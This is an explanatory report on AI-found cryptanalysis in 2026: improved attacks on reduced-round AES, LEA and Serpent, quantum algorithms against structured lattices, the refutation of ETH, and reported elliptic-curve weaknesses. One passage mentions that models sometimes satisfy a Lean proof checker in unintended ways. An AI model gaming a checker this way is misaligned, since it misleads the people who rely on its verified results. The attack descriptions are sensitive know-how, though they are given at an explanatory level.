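A table of 2^200 entries is useless against a cipher with only 2^128 keys, so later work tried to shrink the table. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir cut it to 2^127 entries. They also saved one key-byte guess by recording how often each value appears and ignoring the order. In *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013), Derbez, Fouque and Jean reduced the attack to 2^99 operations, using 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Chosen plaintexts are messages that the attacker selects and gets the victim to encrypt under the secret key.

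The attacker still had to guess one key byte near the output side, repeating the lookup for each of its 256 possible values. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, 2026) explains how Mythos removed this guess.

The S-box looks like a random table but has a simple formula. It takes the inverse of a byte in a number system with 256 elements, applies a fixed linear step, and adds a constant. Because of this formula, the attacker can convert the data so that the list computed from the ciphertexts and the list in the table differ only in that every entry has been multiplied by the same unknown number and shifted by the same unknown amount.

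An example with ordinary numbers shows why that helps. Multiplying 1, 2 and 4 by 3 and adding 10 gives 13, 16 and 22. The gaps are 1 and 2 in the first list and 3 and 6 in the second, so in both lists the second gap is twice the first. Multiplying and shifting a list doesn't change a fingerprint based on such ratios, so the attacker can compare the lists without knowing the multiplier or the shift. The real fingerprint is more complicated because it also has to stay the same when the entries are reordered. Mythos called the technique a Möbius bridge.

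Removing the guess cuts the number of lookups by a factor of 256, but the first version of the fingerprint took about 2^19 steps to compute, which cancelled the gain. Mythos then found several ways to compute it faster. The attack now takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how one counts them, which makes it about 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

Nasr and Carlini also timed the main components on a real processor. Those timings, scaled up to the full attack, give a speed-up of about 360 times over the 2013 attack as published. The speed-up drops to about 115 times if the older attack gets the same programming improvements.

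The attack is still far from practical because it needs as much data as before, 2^105 chosen plaintexts (about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes) encrypted under one key. A million machines, each encrypting a trillion blocks per second, would need about 1.3 million years to produce that data. The same machines could perform another 2^89.3 encryptions in only 24 years.

Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the overall complexity hasn't fallen by the usual measure, the largest of the data, time and memory requirements. They therefore give a second version that balances the three at about 2^96.3 each. The equivalent figure for the 2013 attack is 2^99, so by this measure the second version improves on it by a factor of about 6.5.

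Human specialists were close to the same idea. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. Their paper uses the same inverse in the S-box to reduce the time and memory that the same 2013 attack needs. It also contains two other techniques, so they had probably been working on it for some time.

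### LEA, Serpent and other ciphers

Anthropic also announced attacks on reduced-round versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, but had not yet published a technical paper on these attacks. LEA is a lightweight cipher for low-power devices and part of an international standard. Serpent was the runner-up in the competition that chose AES.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos |
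|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 operations, 2^105 plaintexts | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 operations, same data |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^86 operations, 2^98 plaintext pairs | Under an hour on a desktop, fewer than 2^30 plaintexts |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | 2^90 decryptions, over 2^70 plaintext pairs | Practical key recovery |

The LEA result is in some ways more striking than the AES one because it turns an attack that nobody could run into one that takes an hour. However, the attack doesn't cover 11 of LEA's rounds, and Anthropic was still working out why some keys are harder to recover than others. The model also improved attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, each by less than a factor of ten.

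### How the model worked

For HAWK, Anthropic ran several copies of Mythos as agents that could exchange messages, run mathematical software and read published papers. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking.

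Two of the agents found the key idea together. Both began investigating it, but one soon rejected it as infeasible. The other worked out how to exploit it, and after more messages the two agreed that the attack worked. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models.

The AES result cost about the same. A researcher built a system in which the model could propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, then asked for an attack better than the best published one. Mythos at first made no serious attempt and reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher.

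The researcher replied that the models "tend to think it is impossible" and needed a good deal of prompting. Mythos responded by instructing its agents to look for new ideas, and began to make progress on six rounds. The researcher then suggested seven. After that, the model received only three substantive prompts, none containing any mathematics: to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for something worth publishing. The Möbius bridge appeared three days later. By the time the attack was finished, the model had written about a billion tokens (word fragments).

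Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) describes the run that produced the idea, in an account that Mythos edited for clarity. The agent's role was "inventor", and it had 30 processor cores and 24 hours to find a new kind of attack on six-round AES. It could consult a shared record of work by earlier agents, which had tested about 200 variants of known attacks on six rounds without beating the best published result and had written up many of the dead ends.

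The instructions ruled out five established families of attack as the main approach, including those that use large precomputed tables. Yet the idea the run produced improved a table-based attack. Forbidding the familiar methods may have helped by pushing the agent to study the S-box differently, but Anthropic did not report a comparison that would test this.

### How original were the results?

Anthropic concludes that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gave a more qualified assessment on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the day after the announcement. He considers the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard, but points out that it involves no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks the model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone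 had before, which is what he expects AI to be good at.

The HAWK paper supports both views. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown what an automorphism would make possible, and Ducas had supplied much of the algorithm for finding short vectors. Mythos connected the two. But HAWK's designers and two rounds of public review had missed that connection, even though the 2025 paper described what to look for.

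Green finds the AES result much less interesting. He calls it a modest improvement to a 2013 attack and doubts how real the speed-up is, since nobody can run the attack. Nasr and Carlini's timings partly address that doubt by showing a large gain in the components that can be measured, but they don't make the attack any more practical. The AES result may be the more original of the two, since Bao and colleagues call it surprising that nobody had examined this use of the S-box's inverse.

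How much credit the model deserves is also debatable. The explainer *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) treats Mythos as a tool and the two researchers as responsible for the work. It notes that the model did not decide to study AES or to publish. The mathematical ideas came from the model, but people chose the targets and kept the model from giving up. Without that persistence, the AES project would have ended in its first few runs.

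It is also hard to judge from two successes how often this approach works, because Anthropic did not report how many schemes Mythos attacked without success. CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems that Anthropic released at the same time, should give a better measure.

Green expects AI to make more headway against public-key schemes than against symmetric ciphers. Public-key schemes need tidy mathematical structure, and he thinks too few people have studied the underlying problems to rule out further good attacks. Designers of symmetric ciphers can deliberately make them messy. The July results fit this pattern, though AES has an unusually tidy S-box, which Mythos exploited.

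### Checking took longer than finding

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a fresh HAWK-256 key and seeing whether the recovered key produces valid signatures. The AES attack can't be tested this way. Mythos developed it in about a week, and the two researchers, who were not specialists in cryptography, then spent nearly a month and several hundred hours convincing themselves that it was correct.

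They relied on several partial checks:

- **A miniature AES.** They ran the complete attack on a seven-round version with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all 50 of the random keys in their timing test.
- **Real seven-round AES-128, with help.** They told the program which messages to use and gave it the one correct table entry among about 17 million decoys. It recovered the key in 50 out of 50 trials.
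- **Wrong guesses.** They tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes for a known key. Only the correct value produced a matching fingerprint.
- **A machine-checked proof.** A proof in the Lean language shows that false matches are extremely rare if wrong guesses behave like random data.

The Lean proof applies only to the complete fingerprint, but the attack stores just 13 bytes of it to save space. The randomness of wrong guesses also remains an assumption. The researchers therefore rely on measurements for the real attack's false-match rate. Six cryptographers commented on an early draft, including Dunkelman, Keller, Shamir, Derbez and Jean, whose earlier attacks this one extends.

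Anthropic and Green agree that checking is now the bottleneck. Green warns that models produce results that merely look right more readily than results that are right, so an expert has to spend time on each new claim. A formal proof helps only if someone has confirmed that the theorem is stated correctly. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have written their paper ten times faster if software could check an attack without running it. Straznickas and Weis say that AI-assisted work also makes it harder to credit earlier authors, and they thank the HAWK team for helping them do so for parts of their attack.

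## Do AI discoveries weaken the post-quantum standards?

Unlike HAWK, which was only a candidate, ML-KEM and ML-DSA are finished lattice standards. ML-KEM already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind such schemes, which include results found by an unreleased Claude model. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that, for very large keys, solves structured lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. The other three support the security of lattices without that structure.

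At the key sizes people use, the new algorithm is far slower than existing attacks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, advises organisations that have deployed these schemes to do nothing for now. It is unclear whether anyone can improve the algorithm enough to matter at those key sizes.

### The symmetry in a module lattice

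The secret in ML-KEM-512 is 512 small numbers. In plain learning with errors (LWE), the noisy equations that hide the secret have unrelated random coefficients. ML-KEM instead arranges the 512 numbers as two polynomials with 256 coefficients each, and multiplies polynomials under the rule that x^256 equals −1. A single random polynomial then replaces 256 separate rows of random numbers.

This rule gives the lattice a symmetry. With four coefficients instead of 256, the rule is x^4 = −1, and multiplying 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ by x turns the coefficients (1, 2, 3, 4) into (−4, 1, 2, 3). Each number moves one place to the right, and the last moves to the front with its sign changed. The result is another lattice vector of the same length. An attacker who finds one short vector in such a lattice can therefore get others of the same length by repeatedly multiplying by x.

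Mathematicians call this number system a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. The number of coefficients in each polynomial is the ring's degree, n, and the number of polynomials is the rank, k. A lattice built from k such polynomials is a module lattice, and LWE with this structure is called Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE when k is 1. ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 all have n = 256, with ranks of 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

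Ryan explains that the most practical attacks on these schemes ignore the lattice's structure and treat it like any other lattice. In a 2021 conference talk, *Intractability assumptions on module lattices*, Stehlé reported that no algorithm known at the time did better on module lattices of rank 2 or more than on arbitrary lattices. For rank 1, quantum algorithms could exploit the extra structure, but at practical speeds they found only moderately short vectors, which are not enough to break an encryption scheme. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use ranks of at least 2, so their rank seemed to provide a safety margin.

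Anthropic's algorithm removes that margin in theory. It applies to certain problems on module lattices of any fixed rank, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, if the degree is large enough.

### How long the algorithm takes

The most detailed public evaluation is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Several of the group's cryptographers received the results two weeks before publication. The assessment gives the running time as n^(poly(k) × log n), leaving out smaller factors, where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k, such as k² or k⁴.

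If the rank stays fixed, the running time is quasi-polynomial, between polynomial and exponential. For n = 1,024, the polynomial n³ is 2^30, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, and the exponential 2^n is 2^1024. The gap between the last two widens quickly as n grows, so this is a very large theoretical improvement.

For ML-KEM, n = 256 and log₂ n = 8, so the formula gives 256^8, or 2^64. This number looks alarming at first, because an attack that took 2^64 operations would be a serious practical threat to anyone whose opponent had a large, fast quantum computer.

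However, CIRG estimates that breaking ML-KEM-512 or the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 (about 10^301) quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. The simple calculation gives a much lower figure because it leaves out the polynomial in k and any constant hidden in the formula, both of which multiply the exponent. If together they multiply it by 16, for example, 2^64 becomes 2^1024.

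The next table shows how much depends on the rank. The polynomials are invented for illustration, and the calculation leaves out all other constants.

| Polynomial in k | ML-KEM-512 (k = 2) | ML-KEM-768 (k = 3) | ML-KEM-1024 (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rank has no effect) | 2^64 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| k | 2^128 | 2^192 | 2^256 |
| k² | 2^256 | 2^576 | 2^1024 |
| k⁴ | 2^1024 | 2^5184 | 2^16384 |

The amounts of computation in the second row happen to match the key lengths of AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, the ciphers NIST uses as benchmarks for these three versions. An improved algorithm would therefore have to reduce the computation to about the level of that row, with almost no hidden constant factors, before it endangered ML-KEM's intended security. If it reached the level of the first row, moving to a larger version of ML-KEM would not help at all.

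Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it outperforms other algorithms only on inputs too large for anyone to use. CIRG calls the scale of this attack "galactic", and Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper also uses the word.

### Why ML-KEM escapes the improvement

A designer can make a module lattice harder to attack by raising either n or k. Doubling either number roughly doubles the exponent in the running time of conventional attacks, because that running time depends mainly on the total dimension, n × k.

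The new algorithm's running time depends very differently on n and k. If it is n^(k⁴ × log₂ n), as in the last row of the table, it would be 2^1024 at n = 256 and k = 2. Doubling n to 512 would raise it only to 2^1296, while doubling k to 4 would raise it to 2^16384. The theoretical gain appears when n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k.

This is a fortunate side effect of fixing n, which the designers did so that every security level could use the same fast polynomial arithmetic. Fixing n also means that CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support helps against both the old attacks and the current form of the new one.

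FN-DSA, the lattice signature scheme that NIST has not yet finished standardising, has less of this protection. Both versions have rank 2, but n increases from 512 in the smaller to 1,024 in the larger, which favours the new algorithm. Under the formula, the new algorithm's exponent rises by only about 23% between the two versions, while the exponent of conventional attacks roughly doubles. FN-DSA relies on a related problem called NTRU rather than on Module-LWE. Ryan finds that the result doesn't break FN-DSA but says that cryptographers should reassess the strength of its keys along with those of the other two schemes.

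### What happens to the security proofs

The new algorithm also affects the theoretical case for structured lattices, which rests partly on proofs linking the difficulty of random instances to that of the hardest ones. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that anyone who could solve random instances of Ring-LWE could also use a quantum computer to find fairly short vectors in any rank-1 lattice of the same type. Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé proved the equivalent result for module lattices.

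Those proofs remain correct, but they support the scheme's security only to the extent that the lattice problem is hard. If a quantum computer can solve that problem in quasi-polynomial time, the proofs no longer give a reason to expect the difficulty of breaking the scheme to grow exponentially with n. They never gave precise security levels for ML-KEM's actual parameters, which cryptographers set by estimating how much computation known attacks require.

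The rank may not be a permanent barrier. Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo proved that Module-LWE with rank k and modulus q can be turned into Ring-LWE with modulus q^k. For ML-KEM-512, this would raise the modulus from 3,329 to about 11 million. But it would also make the errors, measured relative to the modulus, more than 22 times as large.

An algorithm for Ring-LWE that could handle the larger modulus and extra noise would therefore also work on Module-LWE. Neither this theorem nor Anthropic's paper provides such an algorithm at ML-KEM's size, but searching for one is a clear starting point for researchers looking for an improvement.

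### Lattices without structure

Anthropic's other three papers are more reassuring. According to CIRG, they strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, which have no polynomial symmetry to exploit. Like security proofs for other public-key schemes, these results don't prove outright that the underlying problem is hard.

Anthropic also told CIRG that it found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better conventional attack on mainstream schemes of either kind. CIRG regards all this as meaningful evidence for the post-quantum security of unstructured schemes. The strength of evidence from a failed search depends on how much effort went into it, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each.

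Other work in 2026 addressed problems closely related to unstructured lattices but did not break them. One example is *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), whose main result ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found in July in a conversation with the paper's author. In the dihedral coset problem, the attacker has to find a secret amount from many quantum states, each of which combines two values that differ by that amount. The problem matters because earlier research proved that LWE is equivalent to a variant of it.

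The new algorithm needs too many of these states to break LWE. The known conversion from LWE produces only a polynomial number of sufficiently clean states, but the algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number. For n = 256, the conversion could produce n³ states, or about 17 million, while the algorithm could need n^(log₂ n), or about 18 billion billion. An attack on LWE would require either an algorithm that needs fewer states or a conversion that produces more. Researchers ran into the same obstacle with a related algorithm in 2025.

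There has also been a small advance with ordinary computers. In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, Hu (2026) proves that certain versions of unstructured LWE can be solved in about 2^(c × n / ln ln n) steps for some constant c. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which makes the algorithm "subexponential". But ln ln n is about 1.8 when n is 512 and only 2.6 when n is a million, so the improvement grows very slowly with n.

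Hu's proof requires every equation to have independent random coefficients, so it doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM, whose equations share coefficients. This limit of the proof isn't evidence that sharing coefficients makes ML-KEM safer.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic published Lean proofs for the four papers. As with the AES attack, a reader still has to check that each Lean theorem matches the paper's claim. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post about the results, makes this point and links to a document in Anthropic's repository about departures from the papers.

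Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that promotes Lean among mathematicians, gives similar advice about proofs in general. It says Lean code is real evidence, but that people should run some tests before relying on code an AI wrote, partly because models sometimes satisfy a checker in unintended ways and because Lean itself has had a bug that could let through an invalid proof.

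The theorems also don't cover the computing resources the attack needs at n = 256, which CIRG calculated separately with help from AI models. That figure applies only to the current attack, and no theorem rules out a more efficient version.

### The refuted hypothesis

A month before the lattice papers, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a well-known assumption about how hard computational problems are. ETH concerns satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "a or b or not c" and "not a or c or d".

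A SAT problem with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. Better algorithms had reduced the work to about 1.3^n steps when each condition has three parts, but the exponent always grew in proportion to n. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was the assumption that this growth is unavoidable. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so refuting it doesn't show that SAT is easy.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. The model's algorithm counts the solutions of such a formula in subexponential time. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic also posted a refutation. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler, 18-page proof. They used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions, but described the main ideas as their own.

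The refutation matters for theory because researchers had used the ETH and a stronger version of it to argue that many other problems, including some exact lattice problems, need exponential time. Those arguments no longer support that conclusion. The problems may still be just as hard, but there would need to be another reason to think so.

OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version in the main text tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A faster version in an appendix does the same whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions.

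The second threshold is a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a formula that large, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Szeider also checked the theorem that OpenAI had verified in Lean. It correctly states the intended result, but with a weaker bound that is still subexponential.

These thresholds are specific to OpenAI's October algorithm. A simpler construction could have lower thresholds, and Szeider's calculation predates the proof by Mazor and Pass. The thresholds would still have to fall enormously to reach formulas small enough to fit in a computer.

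### Turning the refutation against lattices

In principle, an attacker can write the recovery of almost any key as a SAT problem, with variables for the unknown key and for every intermediate step of the calculation. But the intermediate variables usually far outnumber the key bits, so an algorithm that is slightly faster than trying every combination of values for all the variables may be much slower than trying every key.

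*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes a way around this for some structured lattice problems. The paper lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart", a cryptographer. The attack is conditional because it assumes a theorem stated in the work on the ETH. Unlike Anthropic's algorithm, it runs on an ordinary computer.

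The basic version attacks Ring-LWE with a secret made of zeros and ones, and a modulus that is a power of two. It has two main steps:

1. Replace the modulus with a smaller power of two, 2^r. The same secret still satisfies the reduced equations, and fewer bits remain to be described.
2. Write the polynomial multiplication as a network of simple logical constraints, and use the assumed theorem to find a secret that satisfies them.

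The attack helps only if the network in the second step is small enough. If the network has N connections, the running time is 2^(c × N / √log N), where c is an unknown constant. The usual fast method of multiplying polynomials takes about n log n operations. With a network of that size, the exponent would grow like n × √log n, which is faster than the exponent of n for trying every binary secret. Smart's paper reduces the network to about n × r connections for each sample, so for a fixed r the exponent grows more slowly than n.

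A small example shows how weak the gain is. Suppose each error can take four values. One sample is then enough to identify the secret with near certainty, and r is 4. With n = 256, the network has about 1,024 connections. If the unknown constant c is 1, the exponent is 1,024 divided by √10, or about 324. Trying every binary secret would take fewer steps, at 2^256.

Under the same generous assumption, the attack would overtake exhaustive search at n = 16,384. Even that estimate is too optimistic, because the ETH algorithm saves work only on astronomically large inputs. Smart acknowledges that this rules out any concrete crossover point, and presents the derivation for mathematical review rather than as a practical attack.

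The basic version of the method also does not cover ML-KEM, whose modulus is prime and whose secrets are not limited to zeros and ones. The paper extends the method to other moduli and secrets, but only under additional assumptions. CIRG treats such attacks as a separate development from Anthropic's algorithm and describes them as "slightly subexponential".

### How experts judged the results

None of the main reviewers thinks that the published results put encrypted data at risk today. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) notes that the attacks need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Reviewers disagree more about what the discovery means for the future.

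The computer scientist Scott Aaronson initially took the most pessimistic view. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written before Anthropic released the paper, he argued that some of the main post-quantum schemes "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". He accepted that the attack was impractical because of its huge constants, but noted that researchers very often reduce constants.

After the paper appeared, Aaronson added in an update that the computation it requires is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. He wrote that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this. He also recommended commentary by Chris Peikert, one of the cryptographers who introduced Ring-LWE. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the update.

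Some press coverage was much calmer. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, wrote that the research weakened the mathematics behind the two standards "only slightly". That is a fair description of their security at current key sizes, where the published attack changes nothing. But it understates the theoretical result, because cryptographers had expected the computation needed to attack these lattices to grow exponentially with n, even for a quantum computer.

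Anthropic, which found the attack, said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. That is compatible with the confidence expressed three days later by NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, because NIST also called for a fresh look at projections. But Anthropic sounded more worried than NIST about the distant future.

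CIRG's position seems the best supported. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack in the near future, but leaves open whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real schemes. The reduction required is large. Getting from 2^1000 to 2^125 would mean halving the exponent three times, and the true starting point is higher than 2^1000. The attack on HAWK, a major advance, roughly halved the exponent once. But HAWK's designers had not expected that attack either, and both results exploited algebraic structure in the same family of rings.

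The reviewers also agree that organisations should not delay their move to post-quantum cryptography. RSA and elliptic curves remain far easier targets for a quantum computer than post-quantum schemes, and such a computer could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in a few billion basic operations. NIST wants organisations to accelerate the move "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems. Ryan is more cautious about changing systems that already use the new schemes, because a mistake while hurriedly replacing keys is a greater danger than the attack.

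They disagree more about whether structured lattices were the right choice. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022, when NIST selected the schemes, why it didn't accept larger keys in return for a problem less likely to have a clever solution. He expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. CIRG doesn't call for abandoning the current standards, but it strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient. For example, the smallest version of FrodoKEM, which is based on unstructured lattices, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512.

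## What has AI found in the encryption in use today?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet today, and neither company has published them. Outsiders know about them only from a few official statements in December 2026, the NSA's technical guidance and press reports. These sources suggest the weaknesses are in elliptic curves with keys of about 256 bits, which browsers and messaging apps have long used by default, but no official has confirmed this. Researchers also published attacks on current schemes in 2026, but these are far less worrying. In the best known, researchers factored an 896-bit RSA number with Claude's help.

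### The December statements

On 2 December, the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) said in a joint statement on the NSA website that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

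The same day, the NSA issued a more urgent press release. It told operators of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It also described the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

The two documents are compatible if only a few attackers could exploit the discoveries. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, suggests in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the attack may be barely practical, so few organisations could afford to run it. Many other commentators have relied on his analysis.

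On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research that Anthropic had published that Monday. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, but he declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

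NIST's statement, also issued that day, named no affected algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards only after assessing "research results reported by Anthropic". That phrase appears to refer to the published lattice papers, so we can't infer anything from it about the private disclosures.

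OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) gave the fullest account in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", which means no software patch can remove them. They also wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public.

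The companies did not name the affected schemes or give the cost of an attack. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. It is unclear whether the companies found the same weakness. If they did, another lab with a comparable model could probably find it too.

int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post that collects the evidence, raises a further question: what does an attacker need besides the public key? An attack that requires many signatures from one device would threaten relatively few keys. An attack might instead depend on a giant table that someone has to compute only once. Since millions of keys share the same standard curve, the owner of that table could then use it against all of them.

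### Why public-key schemes are the likely target

The strongest clue that the problem is in public-key cryptography rather than AES is the remedy OpenAI and Anthropic recommend. They want organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards because these "rely on different math principles that do not share the same weaknesses". Those standards replace RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves but not AES, so switching to ML-KEM would not fix a problem in AES.

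Another reason hash functions are an unlikely target is that a serious weakness in SHA-2 or SHA-3 would probably affect the standards that the companies describe as unaffected. SLH-DSA depends entirely on hash functions, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA use them internally.

All this is inference. The companies may also have found a smaller weakness in a symmetric cipher and left it out of their advice. But public-key schemes fit the statements much better than anything else.

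It is harder to infer whether the attack needs a quantum computer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, published on 3 December, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London listed three plausible explanations for the warnings:

- Someone has found a new algorithm for one of the problems behind today's schemes, such as factoring or discrete logarithms. If it ran efficiently on ordinary computers, this would be fairly serious.
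- Someone has found a better quantum algorithm for those problems, which would let a smaller or less reliable quantum computer solve them.
- Someone has improved quantum error correction, which would also reduce the size of the machine an attacker needs.

Postlethwaite warned that no public information made any of these more likely than the others. Two days later, the companies' statement made two of them less likely by describing a weakness in the mathematics of encryption that has "always existed". Better error correction would be progress in building quantum computers, so it can hardly be such a weakness. A better quantum algorithm also fits poorly, because cryptographers have known since 1994 that a quantum computer would break these schemes.

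Valsorda had already concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He argued that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned no such advance.

### Clues in the NSA guidance

The NSA published technical guidance with its press release. Valsorda quotes the passages that deal with particular algorithms, which amount to this:

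| Method | Advice to operators |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Move to these |
| RSA with 3,072-bit keys, and the 384-bit curve P-384 | Use as the minimum for root keys when updating infrastructure |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Keep only where older systems require it |
| Elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, EdDSA signatures, pairing-based schemes, DSA and older Diffie–Hellman groups | Check for these in particular |

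The last row covers the two most widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519, which both have keys of about 256 bits. It also covers pairing-based schemes, which use a special operation on elliptic curves and mostly rely on groups of about the same size. Because the row includes these but not RSA, Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

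The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi disagrees with this reading. According to int08h's summary, he argues that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, likewise note that the guidance tells operators to find and remove these methods but does not call any of them broken, and that none were approved for national security systems anyway.

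Kobeissi is right about the list, which the NSA could have written without any new discovery. The stopgaps are more informative, because the NSA would hardly let operators of classified systems fall back on 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 if it knew an easy way to break either. A general break of RSA or of elliptic curves is therefore unlikely, but there could still be a weakness that matters mainly for smaller curves.

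The NSA has also stopped advising against hybrid key exchange, which combines an older scheme with a post-quantum one, and now accepts it for systems that need it. Valsorda takes this as a sign of urgency, because the most widely available post-quantum option is a hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519.

Google's plans are further evidence. According to int08h, on 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Google is also encouraging websites to replace their own P-256 keys. Such a change is disruptive, so Google probably has a specific reason to single out the P-256 curve.

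### Leaks and rumours

Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, confirmed that the company had received a briefing. In a post reproduced by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he called the matter "a big deal" and warned readers about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince later retreated to advising people to follow the NSA guidelines, which still allow RSA.

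Other reports single out elliptic curves. On 3 December, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the elliptic curve P-256 "was broken" and that other schemes were safe for now. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that RSA is unaffected. On 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) summarised a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

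The most specific rumour comes from Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. Cook has heard speculation that a new algorithm cuts the work of attacking an elliptic curve from about the square root of the number of possible keys to about the cube root. An N-bit key would then give N/3 bits of security instead of N/2:

| Curve | Security level today | Level if the rumour is true |
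|---|---|---|
| P-256 and Curve25519 | 128 bits | 85 bits |
| P-384 | 192 bits | 128 bits |
| P-521 | 260 bits | 174 bits |

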